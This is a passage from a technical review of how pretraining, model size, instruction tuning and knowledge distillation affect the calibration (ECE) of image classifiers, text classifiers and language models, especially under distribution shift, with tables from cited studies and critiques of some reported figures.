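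Naganuma and colleagues think some model designs and training recipes fit ImageNet too closely. EfficientNet, for example, came from a search for the best ImageNet accuracy. They recommend large networks pretrained on large datasets with general-purpose methods.

Their results on weight decay during fine-tuning are harder to interpret. In one appendix they report that stronger weight decay improved calibration on PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, but in another they find no clear trend in the same plot.

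This study supports the view that pretrained networks benefit from larger size and more pretraining data, but it included no networks trained from scratch for comparison.

### More pretraining data without a shift

Minderer and colleagues had reached a different result for pretraining data in 2021. They compared two sizes of BiT pretrained on three labelled image collections. They fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet, applied temperature scaling and measured ECE on clean ImageNet images.

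| Pretraining images | ECE, BiT-R50x1 (25.5 million parameters) | ECE, BiT-R101x3 (388 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

Minderer and colleagues describe the increase in pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images as 300-fold, although it is about 230-fold. As the data increased, the smaller network's ECE barely changed. The larger network's ECE varied more, rising and then falling. It was higher than the smaller network's with every collection, by 0.005 to 0.013, so on clean images model size affected ECE more than the amount of pretraining data did. More data raised accuracy, especially for the larger network.

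The networks in the table also differ in how long they were pretrained. Minderer and colleagues therefore trained more BiT networks, varying either the number of images or the number of training steps. The number of images again had little consistent effect on ECE. Longer pretraining made the networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. For BiT-R101x3, classification error fell from 23.2% to 17.6% while ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.028.

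### How the results fit together

The BiT experiment measured ECE on data from the same source as the fine-tuning data, so it does not contradict the other two. If more pretraining data mainly helps a network tell groups of inputs apart, the benefit may appear in ECE only after a shift.

Another difference between the two studies is the amount of task data. The BiT networks all learned the final task from 1.3 million labelled ImageNet images. The network with the least pretraining was pretrained on those same images, so it was in effect trained from scratch, yet its ECE was as low as that of the networks with far more pretraining. In Roschewitz and colleagues' tasks, the training sets were 5 to 37 times smaller, and pretraining improved calibration even on in-distribution data. Pretraining may thus matter most for calibration when the task has few labelled examples, although the two studies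 also differ in architecture and type of pretraining.

Temperature scaling may explain some of the disagreement with Naganuma and colleagues, who report ECE for the fine-tuned networks without it. If more pretraining data mainly reduced average overconfidence, the benefit would appear in their results but not in the BiT table.

The effect of model size on calibration under shift seems to depend on pretraining. Larger networks trained from scratch were no better calibrated than smaller ones, and often worse, whereas larger pretrained networks were usually better calibrated in Naganuma and colleagues' experiments and in most of the model families that Minderer and colleagues tested on corrupted images. The overfitting that Guo and colleagues described in large networks may matter less when a large and varied pretraining set gives them more useful features to learn. To test this directly, researchers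 would have to train several sizes of one architecture, each with and without pretraining, and measure ECE on the same shifted data.

### Very small networks

Many devices cannot run even a 3-million-parameter network. *Pretraining Helps When Capacity Allows* (Muralidharan, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough for microcontrollers, the simple processors in appliances and sensors. The researchers shrank EfficientNet from 3.6 million parameters to 17,000 and MobileNetV3 from 927,000 to 17,000. At each size, they compared networks trained from random starting weights with networks pretrained on ImageNet.

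Most of their experiments concern object detection, in which a network locates objects as well as naming them. In one, they trained detectors on ordinary colour images and tested them on infrared images of the same kind of scene. On one of the two datasets, the benefit of ImageNet pretraining tended to grow with model size for detectors with more than about 100,000 parameters. For smaller detectors, the benefit varied around zero with no consistent trend.

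They also classified DomainNet images from domains that were absent from training. ImageNet pretraining clearly raised accuracy for EfficientNets with at least 501,000 parameters and MobileNets with at least 76,000. For the smallest networks in both families, pretraining made little difference or was slightly worse than training from scratch. The benefit was closely related to the width of the last convolutional layer, which limits how many features reach the classifier. A network with very few features may be unable to represent what it could learn in pretraining.

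The amount of task data also mattered in the infrared test. Pretrained EfficientNets with 17,000 to 219,000 parameters reached their best results with about half of the colour training images, while the same networks trained from scratch needed all the images to come close. So pretraining can still reduce the labelled data needed at model sizes where it no longer improves the final result much.

Muralidharan and colleagues measured accuracy and detection quality but not calibration. In Su and colleagues' experiment, pretraining reduced the rise in ECE partly because accuracy fell less and partly because confidence fell more. Muralidharan and colleagues' results make the first effect less likely in very small networks. If pretraining no longer protects the accuracy of a 17,000-parameter network, only the effect on confidence could remain, and a network with so few features may be unable to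 recognise unfamiliar inputs and so may not lower its confidence on them. The smallest pretrained network for which Naganuma and colleagues measured ECE under shift has 3.2 million parameters, almost 200 times as many.

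## Text classifiers and language models

The pretraining experiments described so far used images. For text, *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) compared two small task models with two pretrained ones. The small models were Decomposable Attention (DA), with 382,000 parameters, and ESIM, with 4 million. Their only pretrained part was GloVe, a published set of vectors that represent individual words. The pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa, have 110 million parameters each and learned from large collections of general text before fine-tuning. RoBERTa was pretrained for longer than BERT and on more text.

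### Small task models against BERT and RoBERTa

Desai and Durrett trained every model on one dataset per task, then tested it on held-out examples from that dataset and on a different dataset for the same task:

- Inference: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? The training set is SNLI, and the shifted set, MNLI, covers several other kinds of text.
- Paraphrase: do two sentences mean the same? The training pairs are questions from the website Quora (QQP), and the shifted pairs are tweets (TwitterPPDB).
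- Common sense: which of four continuations of a sentence is the most plausible? The training set is SWAG. The shifted set, HellaSWAG, exploits statistical biases in pretrained models to mislead them.

The table shows ECE in percentage points on in-distribution and shifted data, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | SNLI → MNLI | QQP → TwitterPPDB | SWAG → HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 1.02 → 8.79 | 3.37 → 9.79 | 5.98 → 40.37 |
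| ESIM | 1.33 → 12.78 | 3.65 → 8.38 | 7.01 → 19.57 |
| BERT | 2.54 → 7.03 | 2.71 → 8.51 | 2.49 → 12.62 |
| RoBERTa | 1.93 → 3.62 | 2.33 → 9.55 | 1.76 → 11.93 |

On MNLI, RoBERTa's ECE was less than a third of ESIM's. Much of this difference comes from accuracy, which fell by 12 points for RoBERTa and 27 for each of the small models.

From SWAG to HellaSWAG, BERT lost 45 points of accuracy and ESIM only 20, yet BERT's ECE rose less, so accuracy cannot explain the result. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so BERT's mean confidence must have fallen by about 30 points or more. DA's mean confidence rose instead. If its calibration error on HellaSWAG was all overconfidence, the rise was from at most 53% to about 73%.

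On tweets, the pretrained models had no clear advantage. RoBERTa's ECE was higher than ESIM's and almost as high as DA's. All four models lost less than 5 points of accuracy, but each model's ECE rose by more than its accuracy fell, so their confidence probably went up. One possible reason is that Quora pairs count as paraphrases if they have the same meaning, while tweets count if they share a link. This difference would be a partial concept shift, which better features cannot correct.

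BERT and RoBERTa have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the differences between them. RoBERTa had the lower ECE on all three in-distribution sets and on two of the three shifted ones, which suggests that more pretraining helps. The comparison with DA and ESIM is less informative because size, architecture and pretraining all differ.

### Label smoothing in text models

Desai and Durrett also fine-tuned both pretrained models with label smoothing, setting the target for the correct class to 0.9.

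| Model | Training | SNLI | MNLI | QQP | TwitterPPDB | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 2.54 | 7.03 | 2.71 | 8.51 | 2.49 | 12.62 |
| BERT | Label smoothing | 7.12 | 3.74 | 6.33 | 6.30 | 10.01 | 5.73 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 1.93 | 3.62 | 2.33 | 9.55 | 1.76 | 11.93 |
| RoBERTa | Label smoothing | 6.38 | 4.50 | 6.11 | 8.91 | 8.81 | 2.14 |

Label smoothing lowered ECE in five of the six tests on shifted data, most for RoBERTa on HellaSWAG, but raised it by 3.6 to 7.5 points on in-distribution data. The smoothed models were probably underconfident before the shift, like the label-smoothed image networks that Minderer and colleagues tested, and the drop in accuracy then offset this. Where accuracy fell less, as for RoBERTa on MNLI, some of the underconfidence may have remained.

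### Pretrained models from 4 to 110 million parameters

Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, fine-tuned five versions of BERT that differ in size but share the same basic design and pretraining data. They range from a 2-layer model with 4 million parameters to the 12-layer BERT-base, with 110 million.

On in-distribution data, the smallest model had the lower ECE on four of six tasks before temperature scaling and on three of six after it:

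| Task | 4 million | 110 million | 4 million, scaled | 110 million, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (SNLI) | 2.61 | 2.70 | 1.14 | 1.30 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 3.61 | 4.72 | 1.80 | 0.82 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 2.25 | 4.31 | 0.95 | 2.08 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 4.49 | 8.07 | 2.46 | 4.45 |
| Paraphrase (QQP) | 3.06 | 1.54 | 1.44 | 0.74 |
| Paraphrase (TwitterPPDB) | 6.27 | 5.73 | 3.99 | 3.40 |

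The smallest model was 4 to 14 points less accurate than BERT-base on these tasks. Its lead in calibration was clearest on CoLA and SST-2, but their test sets have only 532 and 911 sentences, so chance affects those results more.

The order changed when Dan and Roth trained the models on SNLI and tested them on MNLI, or trained on QQP and tested on TwitterPPDB. They also included ALBERT, which has only 12 million parameters because its 12 layers share the same weights.

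| Model (layers, units per layer) | MNLI accuracy | MNLI ECE | MNLI ECE, label smoothing | TwitterPPDB ECE | TwitterPPDB ECE, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2, 128) | 47.7 | 19.6 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| BERT (4, 256) | 56.6 | 15.6 | 6.2 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| BERT (4, 512) | 57.6 | 14.6 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| BERT (8, 512) | 63.1 | 15.4 | 6.9 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| ALBERT (12, 768) | 67.1 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 8.1 | 6.8 |
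| BERT-base (12, 768) | 69.9 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 7.1 |

Without label smoothing, BERT-base had the lowest ECE on both shifted sets, though the differences on tweets were small. On MNLI, its confidence also followed its accuracy more closely. Assuming all the calibration error was overconfidence, BERT-base's confidence fell by about 15 points when its accuracy fell by 19, while the smallest model's confidence fell by about 17 points when its accuracy fell by 34.

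ALBERT was almost as well calibrated under shift as BERT-base, with a ninth of the parameters. The two models have the same number and width of layers, so depth and width may matter more for calibration under shift than the number of separate weights.

With label smoothing, the smallest model had the lowest ECE on both shifted sets. Its accuracy on MNLI also rose, from 47.7% to 56.6%, but remained about 15 points below that of BERT-base with the same training, a gap that its low ECE does not make up for.

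ESIM also has about 4 million parameters. On the same shift from SNLI to MNLI, it had 60.9% accuracy and an ECE of 12.8 points, both better than the smallest BERT's, although only its word vectors were pretrained. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ, but it is consistent with Muralidharan and colleagues' finding that pretraining does little for very small image networks.

Later work sometimes cites only half of Dan and Roth's result. Kim, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, summarise it as showing that smaller pretrained Transformers give more reliable predictions. That holds for some of the in-distribution tests, but it holds for the shifted data only when the models are trained with label smoothing.

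Kim and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on three datasets, using either all the training examples or a tenth of them. With less data, ECE on in-distribution test examples rose from 2.4 to 4.1 points for question types, from 4.1 to 7.4 for film reviews and from 9.5 to 11.4 for newsgroup topics.

### Reading confidence from a language model

BERT, once fine-tuned, has one output per class. A generative language model instead produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It has a probability for each next token but no ready-made confidence in an answer. Surveys such as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe several ways to get one:

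- Answer probabilities: for a multiple-choice question, researchers read the probability of each option's letter. For a longer answer, they can average the log probabilities of its tokens.
- Self-evaluation: they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "true".
- Stated confidence: they ask for a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly likely".
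- Agreement between samples: they ask the same question many times. If seven of ten answers have the same meaning, the confidence is 0.7.

For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the averaged confidence is

$$c = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

If a language model's confidence in an answer is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a confidence of 0.71. This number partly measures how predictable the wording is. "Washington" and "George Washington" are the same answer, but each phrasing gets only part of the probability. Measuring agreement between sampled answers avoids this problem but takes much more computation.

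The same model can have very different calibration errors depending on how its confidence is measured. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice questions. Its ECE was 2.7 points with self-evaluation, 17.3 with stated percentages and 27.5 with verbal phrases.

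Across six chat models, self-evaluated confidence in an answer averaged 16 points higher when the conversation presented the answer as the model's own response than when the user proposed it. Moving the answer into the user's message lowered ECE by an average of 10 points.

### What counts as shifted data for a language model

An image classifier has a known training set, so a researcher can choose test images from a different source. Language model developers train on a large share of all public text and often don't publish their sources. A legal question may be unfamiliar to a classifier trained on film reviews, but a language model has probably learned from many legal texts.

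A language model's training data may even include the test itself. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, points out that a model can appear calibrated because it memorised the answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, think the answers to some of their own published question sets were probably in the models' training data.

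Researchers can approximate a shift in the data by asking a model about events after its training data ended, or by making questions harder in a controlled way. They can also train a model to predict its own success on one kind of task and test it on another. Most comparisons of model sizes use only published exam questions, which are closer to in-distribution data.

### Early results on model size

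In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, calibration improved with model size and when the prompt contained a few solved examples.

Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration depended on the question format. It was good when the model saw all the options with letters and answered with a letter. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. Across tasks, they found no noticeable correlation between the two.

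In one experiment, researchers gave language models an extra output and trained it on trivia questions to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They then tested it on arithmetic, programming and predicting the last word of a story. The extra output still helped distinguish questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks.

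### Calibration after instruction tuning

Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with base models, which have learned only to predict text. Most people use models that have been further trained to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that such models looked poorly calibrated, but fitting a single temperature largely corrected this on several tests.

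Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the change in newer models by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They computed ECE from the probabilities of all four option letters, so the values are not directly comparable with ECE for the chosen answer alone. The tuned models also used their chat template, the format that separates the user's messages from the assistant's.

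| Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy, base → tuned | ECE, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 62.8 → 69.1 | 6.6 → 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 74.0 → 79.3 | 5.7 → 10.9 |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 67.7 → 73.0 | 4.3 → 24.2 |
| Qwen3 | 30 | 81.4 → 83.2 | 4.0 → 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 49.5 → 58.1 | 6.2 → 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 73.0 → 74.5 | 10.3 → 24.5 |

Tuning made every model more accurate but less well calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by an average of 15.8 points, 13.1 from the tuning itself and the rest from the chat template. One explanation, from earlier work that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite, is that the reward models used in reinforcement learning give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct.

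Among the base models, size had little effect. The larger Llama and Qwen models were better calibrated by less than a point, and the larger Gemma was worse by 4 points. Instruction tuning raised ECE by only about half as much or less in the larger model of each family, leaving it with a much lower ECE than the smaller one. The study does not test whether larger models also keep more of their calibration on unfamiliar questions.

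*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) also found that base models improve slowly with size, but it tested a different property. It compared the entropy of the text a model generates, which measures how unpredictable the text is, with the model's loss on human text. Theory predicts that a tenfold increase in size will reduce the mismatch by about a fifth for stories and about half for program code. Measurements on four model families came fairly close to these predictions.

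### Eighty models on one exam

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder 2024 version of MMLU. They measured confidence using token probabilities, percentages the models stated, and hedging words such as "probably", which a separate language model scored.

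Larger models generally had lower ECE. The cleanest comparison is within the Qwen3 family, whose models range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and were trained in similar ways. ECE fell with size, but the gains levelled off, and the 8-billion-parameter model was competitive with the largest. In the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, confidence was often little better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

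Size did not guarantee good calibration. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were among the more accurate models, but their token probabilities were poorly calibrated. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters was about 15 points less accurate than GPT-4.1 but among the best calibrated. It used a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, and this mode lowered expected calibration error (ECE) at every Qwen3 size.

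Comparisons between model families are harder to interpret. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was worse calibrated than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it notes that differences in instruction tuning confound such results.

Even within a model family, larger models may have lower ECE only because they are more accurate. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task, and ECE fell with size because accuracy rose towards the stated confidence. If larger models behave this way under shift, they will be better calibrated only where they are also more accurate.

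Tao and colleagues disagree with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues about instruction tuning. Tao's group found that instruction-tuned Qwen3 models had lower ECE than the base versions at every size and with all three methods of measuring confidence.

The measurements differ enough to explain the conflict. Tao and colleagues measured confidence only in the answer the model gave, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also included the three options it did not choose. Suppose a model states 80% confidence for every option, and its own answers are right 80% of the time. It has no calibration error by the first measure, but a large one when the unchosen options are included. Tao and colleagues also averaged token probabilities over a whole response that included some reasoning, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the probability of a single letter. The tuned models' advantage may partly come from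 following the requested format better.

### Confidence on harder questions

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. They were underconfident on easy sets and overconfident on hard ones, a pattern psychologists have also found in people.

LifeEval varies difficulty without changing the kind of question. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model estimates the age at death and states the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the correct probability.

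When the margin shrank from 20 years to one, average confidence fell from 80.5% to 34.2%, and the correct probability fell from 92.0% to 9.6%. Because confidence fell less, it went from 11.5 points too low to 24.6 points too high.

The larger of two Llama 3.1 models was worse calibrated than the smaller one:

| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Average of five reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
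| Mean correct probability (%) | 48.4 | 53.5 | 54.2 |
| Mean confidence (%) | 59.9 | 72.0 | 53.5 |
| ECE (points) | 14.2 | 18.5 | 3.7 |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.17 |

The larger Llama's estimates were 5 points more likely to be right, but its confidence was 12 points higher. The last row is the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 1 means that confidence does not change with difficulty, and both Llama models came close to that.

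Confidence responded far better in the reasoning models, which included DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models may have calculated the probabilities from life tables learned in training, so the result might not hold for questions without such tables.

### Questions about events after training

Nel tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. The questions, mostly about sport, politics, entertainment and companies, were settled in October and November 2025, after the training data of all five models ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

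| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3 | 73.7 | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1 | 79.4 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3 | 80.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7 | 81.7 | 16.0 |

All five models were overconfident. With 300 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so chance could explain the gap between confidence and accuracy for Claude Opus 4.5 but is unlikely to explain it for the others. The accuracies are also less impressive than they look, because always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time.

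Nel reports much higher ECEs, from 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.5 for GPT-5.2, but these are doubtful. The models had to give the probability of "yes", even when they had answered "no". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50 only once, although most of the correct answers were "no", so it probably often gave its confidence in its own answer instead. Mean confidence avoids this problem because it uses the larger of the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

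The same doubt applies to Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning harms calibration, because it relies mainly on GPT-5.2's ECE. By mean confidence, the three models that Nel describes as using extended or enhanced reasoning were still the most overconfident, contrary to what Tao and colleagues and Michael and colleagues found. But the models Nel tested come from five developers and differ in much more than reasoning.

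The test includes no small models, so it cannot show whether size helps on new events. A better test would give the same questions to models of every size in one family, such as Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and compare how much their confidence and accuracy fall from familiar questions to new ones.

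## Students distilled from larger teachers

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large pretrained model, the teacher. Developers can use it when a device cannot run the large model. Because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as from correct answers, it could in principle inherit the teacher's calibration. In experiments, students often inherited the teacher's level of confidence without its accuracy. Researchers have measured this mainly on in-distribution data.

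### The teacher's probabilities and the matching loss

An ordinary training label only names the correct class. A teacher's output is more informative. For a photograph of a wolf, it might give "wolf" a probability of 0.70, "husky" 0.25 and "fox" 0.05. Distillation uses these probabilities in four steps:

1. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, computes a raw score for each class of a training input.
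2. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities after dividing them by a temperature τ.
3. The student computes its own probabilities for the same input with the same τ.
4. A loss measures the mismatch between the two, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, combine this loss with the ordinary one. Apart from a small term that stabilises training, the loss for one input is

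$$L = (1-\lambda)\,(-\ln q_y) + \lambda\,\tau^2\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k^{(\tau)} \ln q_k^{(\tau)}\Bigr)$$

Here p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities, (τ) marks those computed at temperature τ, and y is the correct class. The weight λ sets how much the teacher counts compared with the label. The second term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The factor τ² keeps that term's strength similar as τ changes.

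A simpler form of distillation trains the student only on the teacher's top choice, which discards the teacher's uncertainty. Suppose the teacher gives one class a probability of 60% on a kind of input, and that class is correct 60% of the time. The label is always that class, so a student that learns it perfectly is 100% confident, which is 40 percentage points too high.

### Distillation temperature and recalibration temperature

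Developers use the distillation temperature τ on both the teacher and the student during training, then remove it. A recalibration temperature changes the confidence of a single model in use.

A teacher with scores of (4, 0) for two classes has a confidence of 0.98. Distillation with a temperature of τ = 4 divides these scores by 4, giving (1, 0) and a confidence of 0.73 during training. A student that matches those probabilities exactly has scores of (4, 0) once τ is removed, so its confidence in use is also 0.98. If the developer first recalibrates the teacher with a temperature of 1.5, the teacher's scores become (2.67, 0), and the matching student has a confidence of 0.94.

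A distillation temperature therefore does not correct an overconfident teacher. It can still affect the student's confidence, because real students do not match their teachers exactly.

### Students that copy confidence but not accuracy

In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) used both temperatures on CIFAR-100. They set τ to 4 and weighted the teacher's probabilities 0.9 and the label 0.1, then repeated the training with the teacher's scores divided by a further 1.5. They chose 1.5 in advance instead of fitting it to held-out data.

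The paper reports the overconfident and underconfident parts of ECE separately. They add up to the ECE, and the overconfident part minus the underconfident part equals mean confidence minus accuracy. The mean confidences in this table were calculated by adding that difference to the accuracy. All values are percentages.

| Teacher and student | Teacher's scores | Accuracy, teacher → student | Confidence, teacher → student | ECE, teacher → student |
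|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 and ShuffleNetV1 | Unchanged | 79.4 → 72.7 | 88.7 → 89.6 | 9.3 → 16.9 |
| ResNet32x4 and ShuffleNetV1 | Divided by 1.5 | 79.4 → 73.7 | 78.8 → 81.9 | 2.9 → 8.7 |
| WRN-40-2 and WRN-16-2 | Unchanged | 75.6 → 75.3 | 86.8 → 86.5 | 11.2 → 11.1 |
| WRN-40-2 and WRN-16-2 | Divided by 1.5 | 75.6 → 75.9 | 77.5 → 78.0 | 3.0 → 3.6 |

Each student's mean confidence was within about 3 points of its teacher's. The WRN student was also as accurate as its teacher, so the two had nearly the same ECE. The ShuffleNet student was 7 points less accurate than its teacher but slightly more confident, which made it far more overconfident. Softening the teacher halved this student's ECE, but it was still overconfident because it was less accurate than its teacher.

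The researchers explain why an overconfident teacher is harmful by treating its output as a mixture of calibrated probabilities and the plain label. If the label makes up 20% of the mixture, its total weight in the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The student then learns less from the teacher's uncertainty and more from a label that gives one class a probability of 1. This explanation depends on the teacher's excess confidence falling on the correct class, which is plausible for training images that the teacher classifies correctly.

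They also compared 17 teachers. The teacher's calibration error, measured over all classes, accounted for 92% of the variation in student accuracy for one student design and 90% for another, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for only 68% and 56%. Teachers differ in many ways, so this correlation could have other causes. The softening experiment is stronger evidence because softening leaves the teacher's accuracy unchanged, and it made the student more accurate in 10 of 11 pairs. All these tests used in-distribution data.

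### A language model as teacher

In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) distilled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, into a text classifier with 86 million. The task was algebra word problems with five possible answers each, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

They compared probabilities from the teacher's own output with those from a probe, a small network that reads the teacher's internal activations at all 28 layers and predicts the answer.

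| Model | Confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5 | 44.7 | 29.8 |
| Student trained on the teacher's output | 48 | 26.6 | 21 |
| Probe | 52 | 50.3 | 2 |
| Student trained on the probe's output | 35.5 | 29.4 | 6.1 |

The first student was less overconfident than its teacher, because its confidence was 26.5 points lower and its accuracy only 18.1 points lower, but it was still badly calibrated. The probe's student was much better calibrated, though no more accurate than a student trained only on labels, which reached 29.3%.

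Brown and Russell attribute the better calibration to uncertainty inside the teacher that is lost at its output. However, the probe also learned from the correct answers to the training questions, while the teacher was not fine-tuned on them, and this difference could account for some of the improvement. They did fine-tune a version of the teacher, but they report only accuracy for that version and its student.

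Brown and Russell report mean confidence, a weaker test than ECE, and only for the algebra questions. Their training and test questions come from the same collection.

### Why matching on training inputs is not enough

The distillation loss compares the student with the teacher only on the training inputs, so it does not measure how they differ on other data. Suppose the training inputs all come from group A, and both models have a confidence of 0.9 on each of them. On a new group B, the teacher's richer features may lower its confidence to 0.6, while the student cannot distinguish B from A and stays at 0.9. If both are right 60% of the time on B, the teacher is calibrated and the student is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

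Even a student that matched its teacher perfectly would keep its calibration under shift only as well as the teacher does. If the teacher is overconfident on B, the student would be too.

Students do not match their teachers perfectly on familiar data either. Busbridge and colleagues trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on one collection of English web text, using only the teacher's probabilities and a distillation temperature of 1. The mismatch between teacher and student grew as the teacher became more capable. Beyond some point, a better teacher produced a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. A larger teacher may stay better calibrated on new data, but a small student may be less able to copy it.

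A developer can compare the models on a wider range of inputs without collecting more human labels, because the teacher can produce probabilities for any input. But those probabilities must be reasonable on the added inputs, which may be unlike anything in the teacher's training data.

### Distillation on blended images

Mixup, one way to create such additional inputs, blends two training images pixel by pixel, for example 60% of a cat and 40% of a dog. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) trained students on these blends, although the teachers had not been trained on any.

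The four teachers were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the task. The student was a version of MobileNetV2. For CIFAR-100, it had about 2.6 million parameters and learned only from the teacher's probabilities, with τ = 2. The table gives ECE in percentage points on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images.

| Teacher | Teacher | Student, ordinary distillation | Student, blended images |
|---|---|---|---|
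| ConvNeXt-Large | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| ViT-B | 1.7 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

Blending lowered the student's ECE for three of the four teachers. The students also tended to err in the same direction as their teachers. ResNet-152 and its students were overconfident, while ConvNeXt-Tiny and its students were underconfident.

A MobileNetV2 trained without a teacher was overconfident by 10 to 14 points. The paper gives its mean confidence as 95.3% in one place and 91.2% in another, both with an accuracy of 81.1%. With a teacher and blended images, confidence minus accuracy ranged from −4 to +5 points.

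The paper also reports large improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but its figures for the networks without a teacher cannot be right. The ImageNet network has a confidence of 86.0% and an accuracy of 70.1%, so its ECE must be at least 15.9 points, but the paper gives 12.7. For the CIFAR-10 network, the paper gives an ECE of 10.7 points, about twice the maximum possible with the stated confidence of 98.6% and accuracy of 96.4%.

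Raising τ from 2 to 10 lowered the student's confidence by 2 to 4 points with every teacher. This reduced ECE for the three overconfident students (from 3.2 to 1.6 points for ViT-B's student) but raised it from 3.6 to 6.7 points for ConvNeXt-Tiny's student, which was underconfident. All four students also lost 0.3 to 1.3 points of accuracy. In these results, the effect of a higher temperature on calibration depends on whether the student starts out overconfident, although Medina and colleagues describe higher temperatures as generally better.

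They also measured how far the student's probabilities were from the teacher's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical. It was 0.04 to 0.07 on ordinary images and 0.22 to 0.82 on blended ones, about 4 to 20 times as large. Close agreement on ordinary images therefore did not mean close agreement on altered ones, even though the students had trained on blends.

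Medina and colleagues consider this divergence beneficial because the students' predictions changed more evenly than the teachers' as one image faded into another. This does not show that the students are better calibrated on shifted data, because a blended image has no single correct class against which to check their confidence.

### Teachers and students on shifted data

Medina and colleagues also tested the students on CIFAR-100 images with six types of corruption at five severities, but they report only accuracy. Under the heaviest fog, the student of ConvNeXt-Large classified 64.9% of images correctly, and the student trained without a teacher 46.9%. Under the strongest loss of contrast, the figures were 65.9% and 26.9%. Under the two strongest levels of pixelation, all four distilled students were less accurate than the one trained without a teacher.

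These figures do not show whether calibration improved, because the distilled students may also have stayed more confident. Computing ECE for teachers and students on the same images would show whether it did, without training new networks.

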